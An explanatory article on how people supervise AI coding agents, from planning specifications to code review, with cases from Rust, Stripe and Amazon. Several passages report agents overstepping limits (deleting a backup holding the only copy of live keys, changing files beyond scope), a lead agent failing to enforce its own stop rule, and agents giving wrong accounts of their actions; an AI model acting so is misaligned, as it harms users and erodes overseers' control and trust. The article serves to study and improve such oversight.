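# Human supervision of AI agents: what people still do when agents write the software

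## What it means to supervise a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a software task in many steps, reading and editing files, running commands and testing the result. Supervision is everything a person does to direct and check that work: setting the goal, watching the agent, answering its questions, correcting it, and deciding whether to use the finished code. Agents now write much of the code at many software firms, so people who used to write the code themselves spend a growing part of their day supervising.

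A coding agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a loop in which the model calls tools that read files, execute commands or run tests, then receives the results and continues until the agent reaches its goal or meets a stopping condition. While a chatbot can suggest a repair, an agent can make it, find that it doesn't work, and make another.

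### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a subscription business has a billing bug that charges some customers twice when a card payment fails and the system retries it. An agent will work on a separate copy of the business's shared source code until someone accepts the result.

The person starts by writing a request, which can be a chat message or an issue (a written report of a fault) that the person assigns to the agent as they would to a colleague. The request can be short. Patrick McKenzie, who publishes a newsletter on finance and technology, annotated a January 2026 session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *Claude Code makes several thousand dollars in 30 minutes, with Patrick McKenzie*. He asked for a way to find subscribers whose renewal payments had failed and email them. He named one piece of existing code and left the agent to find the rest. In under five minutes,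 it wrote 809 lines across seven files. McKenzie had guessed the job would take him one to three full days, and had put it off for years.

Before the agent changes any code, the person can ask it for a plan. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* recommends revising the plan with the agent until it matches what the person wants. For the double charge, the agent might propose that the system check whether the first payment went through before trying again. Someone who knows that the fault lies elsewhere can say so in a sentence at this stage.

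The agent then searches for the code that handles retries, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. How often a person must act during this stage depends largely on a setting. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode, in which the agent stops before every file edit and every command to ask for permission with an approval prompt. In the automatic mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, screens most actions and blocks the dangerous ones without asking the person. Recent versions start in automatic mode, so a person who never changes the setting no longer approves most individual steps.

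The person can still watch the agent work. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a running log of the agent's reasoning and the tools it has used. Below the log is a box where the person can type corrections, which take effect once the agent finishes its current step. The person can also stop the session. The agent may ask the person a question, which is one form of escalation, where an agent passes a decision to a person.

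When the tests pass, the agent or the person submits the work as a change, a proposed set of edits to the codebase. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists the names companies use for a change, including "pull request" at GitHub, "diff" at Facebook and "changelist" at Google. Someone reviews the change, asks for any corrections it needs, and merges it into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a team requires approval before merging, it must come from someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. GitHub thus treats that person as an author of the change, and lists them as co-author in the project's history.

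If customers still pay twice after the merge, the team can revert the change, which restores the old code but doesn't refund anyone. Claude Code's undo feature, too, can restore files but can't reverse what the agent has done to a database or another remote system. McKenzie had no separate test system, so every email would go to a real subscriber. He spent little effort on the code and instead checked the list of customers just before the emails went out, to make sure the agent had picked the right ones.

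### Code review before agents

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a change before it is merged. It began as a much heavier procedure. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the method IBM had been using. The team had about four members: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, ideally from an unrelated project. They studied the material alone, then met. One of them, usually the coder, talked the group through the program until they had covered every piece of logic and followed every branch at least once. The group recorded errors and left the repairs for later, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. The coder then fixed the errors, and the moderator checked the fixes.

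Code inspection was slow. For systems software, Fagan put the pace of an inspection meeting at about 150 lines of code an hour, and he advised against sessions longer than two hours because teams then found fewer errors. He argued that inspections were still worthwhile because an error cost 10 to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early. In his best case, a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82% of all errors discovered by the end of its first six months of use. That figure comes from a single program by two programmers, and Fagan was promoting his own method. In another case, from systems programming, inspections found about two thirds of the errors.

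Few companies work this way now. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes that Google's developers made between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and passed review in under four hours. The reviewer read the old and new code on a web page, without a meeting, commented on particular lines, and approved the change once the author had dealt with the comments. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

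People usually give four purposes for code review: finding defects, keeping the code to the team's standards, spreading knowledge of how the code works, and keeping the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus uses this list and credits it to *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), a study at Microsoft. That study also lists finding better alternative solutions and sharing ownership of the code. Of the 873 programmers it surveyed, 44% ranked finding defects first, 39% improving the code, 9% team awareness, and 8% spreading knowledge.

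Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject and found that only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned readability, tidiness and good practice. Counting comments can mislead, since one serious bug matters more than many remarks about style. But Google's history also suggests that review is for more than finding defects. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. If so, a machine that found every defect would do only part of a reviewer's job, and a team that relied on it might end up with working code that none of its members could explain.

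### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe how closely a person follows an agent. A person is in the loop when the work waits for their approval. A person on the loop watches while the agent works and can step in. A person out of the loop sets the task and sees only the result. Engineers earlier had to decide how closely people should oversee automated aircraft and industrial plants. Thomas Sheridan called this kind of oversight supervisory control.

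The three arrangements differ in what happens when the person steps away. If the person is in the loop, the work stops. If they are on the loop, it continues unwatched until they return. If they are out of the loop, their absence makes no difference.

One task can mix these arrangements. The developer with the billing bug may be on the loop while the agent edits files and in the loop at the merge. A required approval doesn't guarantee much by itself. A reviewer who approves changes without examining them enough to find their faults is rubber-stamping, and is in the loop only formally.

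Writers on software use "on the loop" in different senses. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) describes the person on the loop as someone who improves the agent's instructions, its automatic checks and the order in which it works. When the agent writes bad code, a developer in the loop fixes the code, while Morris's developer on the loop fixes whatever led the agent to write it. This differs from watching a log, ready to stop the agent, though one person can do both.

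### From completing lines to working for hours

Over a few years, programmers have become less directly involved in the code that AI writes for them. Early AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Chat assistants could write longer passages, but Anthropic notes that, unlike agents, they respond only with text that the person must then apply. Agents inside the programmer's editor applied the changes themselves but still needed close supervision. In March 2025 a Thoughtworks developer wrote, in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), of having "intervened, corrected and steered all the time" even in successful sessions. Monperrus reports that results on SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in open-source Python projects, rose from under 2% solved to more than 70% in roughly two years. Some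 agents also moved off the programmer's machine. GitHub's cloud agent, for example, works in the background and leaves a change for someone to look at later. By June 2026, Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) described a solo developer, Kun Chen, who writes detailed plans, lets agents work from them for hours, and has largely stopped reviewing code.

### Why review became the constraint

Osmani traces the strain on review to a change in how fast code is written relative to how fast people can read it. A senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior colleague could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Agents now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

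Older figures suggest that people review code far more slowly than agents write it. At Fagan's pace for systems software, an inspection team would need more than five hours of meetings to get through McKenzie's 809 lines, which the agent wrote in less than five minutes. Even at the much quicker rate he recorded for the Aetna program, the team would need an hour and a half. Google's lighter process also depended on a balance between writing and reviewing. The median developer there wrote about three changes a week, reviewed four, and spent 2.6 hours on reviewing. If every developer sent out five times as many changes of the same size, and each took as long to read, reviewing would take some 13 hours a week. How much the volume of code has actually grown is a separate question, but on the same assumptions even a doubling would add 2.6 hours of reviewing a week.

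Speed is only part of the problem, because reading code always took more effort than Osmani implies. The reviewers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding a change, especially the reason for it, and 91% of the programmers surveyed said that unfamiliar files took them longer. Reviewers often solved the problem by going to ask the author in person. With an agent's change, there may be no colleague who has thought the code through. Osmani observes that agents reason about their choices as they work, but that this reasoning is usually lost once the code is done, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He thinks the agent can fix this by attaching a record of what it tried to do and what it ruled out. GitHub already links each of its agent's commits, the saved steps that make up a change, to the session log. But a log still takes time to read, and the reviewer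 can't learn from it whether the task was worth doing.

### Three views of human approval

People who agree that review is under strain disagree about what to do. Some think a person should approve every change before it merges, however capable the agent. Others favor risk-based review, which would use an estimate of each change's risk to decide whether a person must approve it. A person would have to approve a new payment system, for example, but not a spelling correction. Still others think agents should do the checking and no change should have to wait for a person. Monperrus argues for most of this last position, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

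The choice between these views turns on four questions:

- Do people catch mistakes that AI reviewers miss, and do they still catch them when the queue is long?
- Do agents ask for help at the moments when a person's answer would change the outcome?
- How many agents can one person oversee before the oversight becomes a formality?
- Will the supervisory jobs last, and who will be able to do them once fewer people learn the trade by writing code?

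## How people set goals for agents and follow the work

The three views differ over what happens at the end of a task, but in all three someone still has to tell the agent what to do and check its progress. Engineers described this pattern of work in the 1980s for people supervising autopilots, power stations and undersea robots.

### Sheridan's five steps

In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared the person in charge of an automated machine to the manager of a staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

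They divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when the automatic controls can't cope, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used the word "teach" for giving instructions and treated noticing that the machine had failed or finished as a separate step.

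A pilot, for instance, chooses a route, enters it into the autopilot, watches the instruments and takes the controls if something goes wrong. These steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments happen quickly, new instructions after an intervention take longer, and lessons affect the next plan only after a long delay.

Unlike an autopilot, which holds whatever altitude the pilot enters, a coding agent decides how to reach a goal. This changes the supervisor's work enough that the old scheme no longer quite fits.

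### Seven stages for coding agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) revised Sheridan's scheme after watching 19 developers supervise their usual agents. Each developer had at least three years' experience and brought a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding sound effects to a game. They worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a set of stages from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, dropping one stage and adding one loop.

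| Stage | What the developer does | Sheridan's step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach in writing | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Part of Monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after an intervention |
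| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Intervene |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files for later tasks | Learn |

Sheridan separated planning from teaching because an operator had to translate a plan into commands that the machine could execute. A coding agent reads ordinary language, so a sufficiently detailed plan already works as the instruction. One participant told Park and colleagues that "the planning itself was the teaching." The only teaching left is correcting the agent after it has produced something. Skipping the translation saves time, but it also removes a chance to notice that the plan is vague, as when an operator has to enter an altitude that the plan doesn't specify.

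Review became a separate stage because a coding agent delivers a finished result, which the developer can inspect at leisure. Sheridan treated judging the result as part of watching the machine, but the developers treated it as different work. One said that a plan never includes everything he wants, that the agent guesses to fill the gaps, and that he can see the guesses only when he reviews the result. Developers often checked in several ways, such as by running the tests and then using the new feature by hand.

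If the work is wrong, developers can either explain the mistake to the agent or fix it themselves. Several fixed small things themselves because typing the explanation would have taken longer. Sheridan and Hennessy had similarly seen that operators who distrust a machine spend more time checking it and, past some point, would rather do the job themselves. After the correction, developers review the work again. They can also update assets. For example, one developer keeps a file of every mistake the agent makes so that the agent can read it before the next task.

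Park and colleagues then used the stages to sort discussions on Reddit. They used an OpenAI model to help select the 102 threads with the most material on supervision from 41,757 posts made between May and August 2026. They marked 1,114 relevant passages in a first batch of 30 threads. A third of the passages were about review and 18% about planning, while monitoring and waiting accounted for less than 7% each. These figures measure what people find worth writing about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The writers were also more enthusiastic about agents than most programmers are, since 96 of the 102 threads came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

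### From a vague request to a usable one

Many of the Reddit developers put most of their effort into planning, because they expected to spend less on watching and correcting later. The double-charge bug shows what that effort consists of. A developer in a hurry might write:

> Fix the bug where some customers get charged twice.

A colleague would probably ask a question or two. An agent might switch off retries, which would stop the double charges but also lose every renewal that needed a second try. It might refund the second charge after taking it, or fix some other cause of double charging, such as a customer pressing the payment button twice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a test of agents given harmless but similarly incomplete instructions for running software systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents acted and overstepped far more often than they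 completed the task safely.

A usable specification for the same bug could run to eight lines:

> - Goal: The system must take at most one payment per invoice, even when it retries a payment that seemed to fail.
> - Example: A first payment of $20 times out, but the bank has taken the money. The retry finds that payment, marks the invoice as paid and charges nothing.
> - Keep: If the bank declined the first payment, the retry must still go ahead.
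> - Files: Change only the payment retry file and its test file.
> - Not part of this task: Refunds, customer emails and the timing of retries.
> - Testing: Use the payment company's test mode. Never charge a real card.
> - Done when: A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, all existing billing tests pass, and no other file has changed.
> - Stop and ask if: The fix needs another file, or three attempts have failed.

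The goal describes an outcome that someone can check. It rules out the refund, because the system would still have taken two payments. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) drew 40 such writing practices from the specifications in 114 open-source projects. One project's specification required results within 5 seconds on networks of up to 500 devices, instead of just "fast" queries. A practitioner they interviewed said his team uses "must" and avoids "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

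The example points the agent to the right fault, a payment that went through but that the system did not detect. One developer on Reddit advises starting any new feature by writing "the example you wish worked." Others supply a diagram, or pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) for the agent to fill in. But an agent can take an example too literally. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent built exactly that route, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. Developers therefore have to state the general goal alongside the example, or the agent may write code that handles only the case described.

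The line about declined payments stops the agent from fixing the bug by disabling retries. The lists of files and exclusions keep it from also rewriting the checkout page or the emails. Before prompting, one developer on Reddit writes what he calls a "change contract", listing the allowed files, the expected behavior and whatever the agent must leave alone. Someone has to review any extra change, even one that looks reasonable.

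Some experimental evidence suggests that agents overstep less often when the prompt states the scope of the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless tasks that offered chances to do too much. In one, the user asks for a quick clean-up of a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup with the only copy of the company's live passwords and keys. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agent products deleted the backup. A pilot used 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt ended with a statement of what it covered. The agent never went beyond the request when the statement was there, but did so in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%) without it. The pilot used Claude Code running GLM-4.6, another company's model, but in larger tests removing the statement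 raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points with every model that the researchers compared across products.

Qu and colleagues read this as a warning to people who design tests. An agent that obeys a stated boundary may just be matching the text, so the designers can't tell whether it would have found the boundary unaided. Matching the text is good enough for a supervisor, but it protects only what the supervisor thought to mention.

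The line on testing prevents the agent from charging real customers to test its repair. The "done when" line keeps the agent from stopping too early or carrying on too long. Only a test that fails on the old code shows that the agent has reproduced the bug. Making unchanged files a condition of finishing also gives the agent no reason to start improving nearby code. The last line stops the agent from widening the task on its own or trying the same repair all night, but one line can't settle the harder problem of when agents should ask.

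In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) recommends a similar contract before every run. His version adds a list of tools the agent may use and a budget for time and tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. He also asks for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as logs or database records.

Claudino and colleagues found that 11.8% of commits were bug fixes in the projects with the best specifications, against 20.4% in the projects with the worst. But the better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors against 3, and a larger or better-run team might have fewer bugs to fix for other reasons. Results on the density of bugs in the code were mixed. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, who reported more reliable agents but more time spent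 on planning and review. The practitioners used written specifications selectively, mainly for new features. Detail about how the code should work may help the agent, but it goes out of date when the code changes. An eight-line specification is probably worth writing for a fault that takes customers' money, but not for a misspelled label.

### Letting the agent question the plan

People can't specify what they haven't thought of, so developers get agents to look for the gaps. Some use a ready-made instruction called "grill-me", which makes the agent interview them about a feature until it has no questions left. Others have one model write the plan and another company's model criticize it, passing comments back and forth until the two agree. With the billing bug, an agent might ask what the system should do if the bank doesn't answer when asked about the first payment. Charging again could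 mean a double payment, but the renewal could be lost if the system waits. The eight lines don't cover this business decision. Claudino and colleagues recommend marking such points in the text as unresolved.

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also challenged their agents' plans, for example by asking why a design needed two classes (units of code) instead of one. If the agent still misunderstood, one developer wrote the core of the code himself and left the rest to the agent. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give. One caught himself telling the agent to use Python in a project where that was obvious. Another compared writing a good prompt to writing a story, and said he had the pieces in his head but not the order.

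Small tasks make this easier. If the developer specifies what a function receives and what it must return, the agent has few decisions left to get wrong, and the developer can test the function separately. One Reddit developer now divides features into smaller pieces than he did when he wrote the code himself. For the billing bug, the first task might be just to write the test that reproduces the double charge. Finding the customers who have already paid twice would be a separate task with its own limits.

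### Why written limits sometimes fail

Agents don't always follow the instructions people write. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two causes. An agent may overlook a relevant instruction, or it may copy patterns in the surrounding code or take a shortcut to finish the task instead of following the instruction. The paper proposes turning the instructions into automatic checks that immediately report violations to the agent.

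Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, tested a system made almost entirely of written rules. The user approved each stage, from the specification to the list of tasks, and each task named the files that an agent could change. The agents doing the tasks mostly complied, leaving only one undeclared change in the output folder. A lead agent checked the folder after each group of tasks, and the rules required it to stop if it found undeclared changes. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. The damage was small because most of the changes came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from the computing environment. Although the researchers ran all seven projects themselves, the result suggests that a supervisor shouldn't rely on an agent to enforce rules on itself. Abdo and Brom also cite a scientific software project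 in which a loop ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30 that was stated only in the prompt.

Developers therefore move important rules out of the prompt. Some keep a deny list of actions that the agent's software blocks. Others use hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments. A Reddit developer pointed out that an agent can read a written rule and stop following it as the conversation grows, while a hook runs every time. For the billing bug, a hook could reject any edit outside the two permitted files, but it couldn't check whether an edit inside them was good.

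### Watching, and not watching

Park and colleagues found that developers who follow an agent's reasoning and commands look for signs that it is changing the success criteria, wandering off the plan, or no longer making progress. Developers can often judge intermediate results more quickly than reasoning. If the agent's first test of the double charge passes on the old code, the agent has misunderstood the bug, and the developer can stop it after a few minutes instead of reviewing a useless repair an hour later.

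Few people watch an agent the whole time. One participant said he reads for a bit, does something else, and stops the agent if he comes back to something that looks badly wrong. Another plans the next task while he waits, and a third admitted to watching YouTube. Some developers have automated part of the watching. One assigned other agents to notice when an agent was stuck and help it. Another built a relay that passes messages between two agents. If anything odd happens, the relay freezes and alerts him. A third set up a hook that runs the most relevant test after each edit, so that faults show up before the agent builds on them. On Reddit, some people say they leave agents running for days if the plan is good enough. These are self-reports, and nobody checked the resulting code.

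The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched even less. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour his agent began to do things he hadn't asked for. There was also reason to distrust the log, since one developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time, and the wrong ones were worded just as confidently.

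Correcting an agent mid-task didn't work well for them either. One developer's new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so she stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Some of Park's participants did send corrections without stopping the agent. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and agents may have become easier to redirect since then.

### Efficient rather than perfect

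Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and sorted their oversight into four forms. Before any task, developers set up controls such as permissions and standing instructions. They then planned with the agent, sometimes monitored it, and reviewed what it produced. Review was the form they talked about most, and they had found ways to shorten it:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
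- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight and regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more than anyone can examine. That description seems fair, but most of the shortcuts involve checking something else the agent wrote instead of the code, such as a plan, a summary or, often, the tests. If the agent misunderstood the double charge, it could describe the wrong bug in its plan, write a test for that bug, and correctly report that the test passes. The shortcut that relies on trust is weakest for code a developer can't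 judge, which is where they most need help.

Not everyone took the shortcuts, and the same person could be strict on one project and relaxed on another. One developer approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes he needed only for a demonstration. Corrections added work because the agent's second attempt could change code the developer had already read.

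Studies this small can show what people do and why, but they are poor evidence of how many people do it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous computing budgets and early access to new tools. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements. Even a random sample of 17 would miss a habit shared by one developer in six about one time in 20, and this sample wasn't random. The 19 people in Park's study worked under observation for 40 minutes, which is too short to show how anyone supervises a project that lasts weeks. The researchers also explained Sheridan's scheme to them before they drew their diagrams, which may be partly why the diagrams resemble it. Neither study measured whether any way of supervising led to fewer faults. Park and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether more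 planning reduces later correction, though many of the developers they quote are sure that it does.

### How the job changes as people delegate more

In *The future of agentic coding*, Osmani (2026) describes two kinds of supervisor. A conductor supervises one agent through every step and is busy nearly all the time the agent is working. An orchestrator sets up a system of agents and hears only about its problems, working mostly on describing the tasks and checking the results, with little to do in between. Osmani's later scale has six levels.

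| Level | What the agents do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Assist | Suggest code | Decides on each suggestion |
| 1. Supervised action | Edit and run commands, but ask before anything consequential | Answers each request |
| 2. Scoped task | Carry out one bounded task | Sets the goal and limits, stays nearby, checks the evidence |
| 3. Goal-driven work | Plan, act and test until they meet a condition | Chooses a condition that a machine can measure |
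| 4. Parallel work | Work on separate pieces at the same time | Divides the work and reviews each piece |
| 5. Management by exception | A manager agent assigns, checks and repeats tasks | Sets the policies and decides the cases passed up |

The eight-line specification belongs to level 2. At level 1 the developer could leave out most of it, because each approval prompt would be a chance to object, although people who answer many prompts tend to stop telling them apart. At level 3 a goal like "make billing more reliable" would be useless, since the agent couldn't tell when to stop. At level 4 the main risk is dividing the work badly, because two agents that both edit the retry code will produce conflicting changes. By level 5 the person may never see the task, and has to decide in advance which billing faults a manager agent should report to someone. Osmani warns that people at this level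 can end up with long review queues and too many alerts.

The scale is the judgment of one practitioner, Osmani, who notes that it mixes how much a person lets one agent do on its own with how many agents they can coordinate. Usage data offers some support for the direction of the change. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions.

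For Osmani, the right level depends on how soon people would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what evidence would show that the work is right. He doesn't treat a higher level as an achievement. He would give an agent more freedom on a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback than on documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source. With the double charge, a test can show that the repair handles a timeout, and the team can restore the old code in minutes, but the business might learn of a bad repair only when customers complain, after it has taken their money. A developer could reasonably let the agent work alone on the code and in test mode all afternoon, and still want to decide when the new version starts charging real cards.

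## The case for a person approving every change

Suppose the agent has finished the billing repair, every test passes, and the developer who set the task is happy with it. Under the strictest of the three views, the repair still can't be merged until a person has read and approved it. Greg Foster of Graphite, which sells code review tools, holds this view. As Osmani (2026) reports in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Foster doesn't expect AI agents ever to become "a stand-in for an actual human engineer signing off on a pull request." He sees a huge risk in shipping code "never actually read or understood by a fellow human."

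A team that requires a person to approve every change can still let agents work unwatched for hours, because approval is needed only before the merge. Supporters of the rule give three arguments: a person can catch plausible errors the agent missed, a team that reads its changes can still understand its own system, and a named person can answer for the result. Each argument supports a somewhat different rule.

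### Errors that look right

A polished, well-tested change used to be a sign that its author had worked hard on it and understood it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that the developers of the Rust programming language can no longer rely on that sign. The author may not understand the code, so a reviewer can't decide how closely to read a change from how it looks.

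To fix the billing bug, the agent might treat a payment as a duplicate if the same customer has already paid the same amount that day. The code is tidy, the new test passes, and the system never takes more than one payment per invoice, as the specification requires. But some customers have two $20 subscriptions that renew together, and the system now charges them for only one. A colleague who has dealt with those customers would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. An AI reviewer that has only the code and the specification could easily make the same assumption as the agent.

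AI reviewers may also be too lenient. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* warns that language models sometimes prefer text written by a language model, especially by the same model, and advises against making the model that produced a change its only reviewer. A team can deal with this by using another company's model. It can also write down the fact about double subscriptions where an AI reviewer will find it. So the argument for an independent human check depends on how often people notice what a well-informed AI reviewer misses, and it would weaken if AI reviewers improved enough.

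Nelson's reply depends less on who finds more bugs. Nelson says most of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change takes a good approach and whether the project should make it at all: "reviewing is made of decisions." An AI reviewer can offer an opinion, but the maintainers have to keep working with the code and plan what comes next. That is a good reason for people to make these decisions, but a weaker reason to make them after the code is written, since a team could settle the approach when it approves the agent's plan.

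### Rust's rules for AI-written changes

Five Rust teams adopted Nelson's policy in August 2026. It covers the repository that holds Rust's compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into something a computer can run, and its standard library. Contributors may use AI privately as they like, and may use it to find bugs or comment on other people's changes if they disclose it. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, a non-trivial change that an AI wrote has to meet five conditions:

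- Pre-arranged: A reviewer has agreed beforehand to review an AI-written change.
- Non-critical: The change is extremely unlikely to damage soundness, Rust's guarantee that ordinary code can't do things like corrupt memory.
- High-quality: It meets at least the standard for other code.
- Well-tested: The tests cover every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no tests, the author must write some or withdraw the change.
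- Well-reviewed: The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully.

Reviewers must reject AI-written changes to code that affects soundness, error messages that users see, public documentation, and comments that explain why risky code is safe. Members of the Rust organization who know the area well are exempt from the ban on soundness code, though the project strongly discourages them from using the exemption. When in doubt, reviewers should refuse AI-written code for parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong."

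That test shows the limit of what the project expects from review. The project restricts who may write its most delicate code, whereas it could accept AI-written code anywhere if reviewers could reliably catch plausible errors by reading. So even people who insist on human approval don't treat it as enough on its own.

An AI reviewer can advise but can't replace a human reviewer. If it objects to a change, a person has to endorse the objection before it can hold up the change. A Rust team may still decide that some code can merge without review, but it can't count an AI's approval as a review. Human review of every change is therefore a firm rule only for AI-written code.

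The policy also rations reviewers' time. When Nelson announced it, the repository had 1,281 open changes, and there had long been more people willing to write code than to review it. If AI-written changes make up more than half of those merged in a six-week period, the project stops merging new AI-written changes for at least ten days and until their share falls below half. A project run largely by consensus among contributors can slow down like this more easily than a business with paying customers and competitors.

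The project concedes that it can't enforce many of these rules, but it wants anyone who breaks them to do so knowingly. The policy is also a compromise among people who disagree about AI, some of whom object to any use of it, and Nelson doesn't defend every clause. It therefore isn't a settled finding about which AI-written code is safe.

### Keeping the system understandable

Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which some supporters of the strict view value as much as catching bugs. Osmani asks how an engineer called at 2 a.m. will repair code that its own author can't explain. Suppose that six months after the billing repair, the payment company changes how it reports timeouts, and renewals start to fail on a Saturday night. Someone who read the repair may remember that the system now looks for an earlier payment before it tries again, but if nobody read it, the engineer on duty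 has to investigate without that knowledge.

Nelson similarly wants contributors to have a mental model of the code, not just to make it work. Osmani describes how the maintainers of OCaml, another programming language, turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated change because nobody had time to review that much code, even though it wasn't necessarily bad. The maintainers also found AI-written code more tiring to review than code written by people.

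One could reply that the engineer on duty can ask an agent to explain the code. That will often work, although the engineer then has to judge the explanation under pressure, with customers waiting. How much people still understand of software they only read is a separate and difficult question. But even if reading works well, the need to understand a change is not a reason to delay it, because the team can read it the next day.

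### How Stripe reviews agent-written code

Stripe, a payments company, shows that people can keep approving changes when agents write a lot of the code. An engineer typically starts an agent, called a minion, with a message in the workplace chat program Slack and gets back a finished change with no interaction in between. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the engineer then looks at the code and either gives the agent further instructions or opens the change and asks another engineer to review it. So two people normally see each agent-written change.

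Nobody supervises the agent while it works. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains that each agent runs on a separate machine with no access to real customer data, live services or the open internet. A mistake can damage only that machine, so Stripe lets the agents run without approval prompts. Before a person sees the change, automatic checks run on it, including relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If tests fail, the agent gets one more try, and then the work goes back to the engineer.

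In early 2026 Stripe merged more than 1,300 changes a week that contained no human-written code. Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager there, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026) that "All code is human-reviewed." Google's developers spent about 40 minutes on each change they reviewed in the mid-2010s. At that rate, one reviewer per change would take about 850 hours a week at Stripe, or the full working time of some 21 people. A large company whose software handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year can probably spare that many people, though ten times as many changes would take more than 200.

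Stripe's example shows that a company can have a person approve every change, even at more than a thousand changes a week. Stripe hasn't published how long its reviewers spend on a change, how often they reject one, or how many faults reach customers, so the example doesn't show how carefully they read.

### What Amazon ordered after its outages

Amazon is often cited as a company that went back to human approval, but what it ordered is disputed. Its retail website had several failures in early March 2026, one of which left customers unable to check out or see prices for nearly six hours. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, cites reports of 120,000 lost orders from a failure on March 2 and another 6.3 million from one on March 5.

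Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's retail site, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on March 10. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, his briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. The note also listed new uses of generative AI, without established safeguards, among the factors behind a run of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note.

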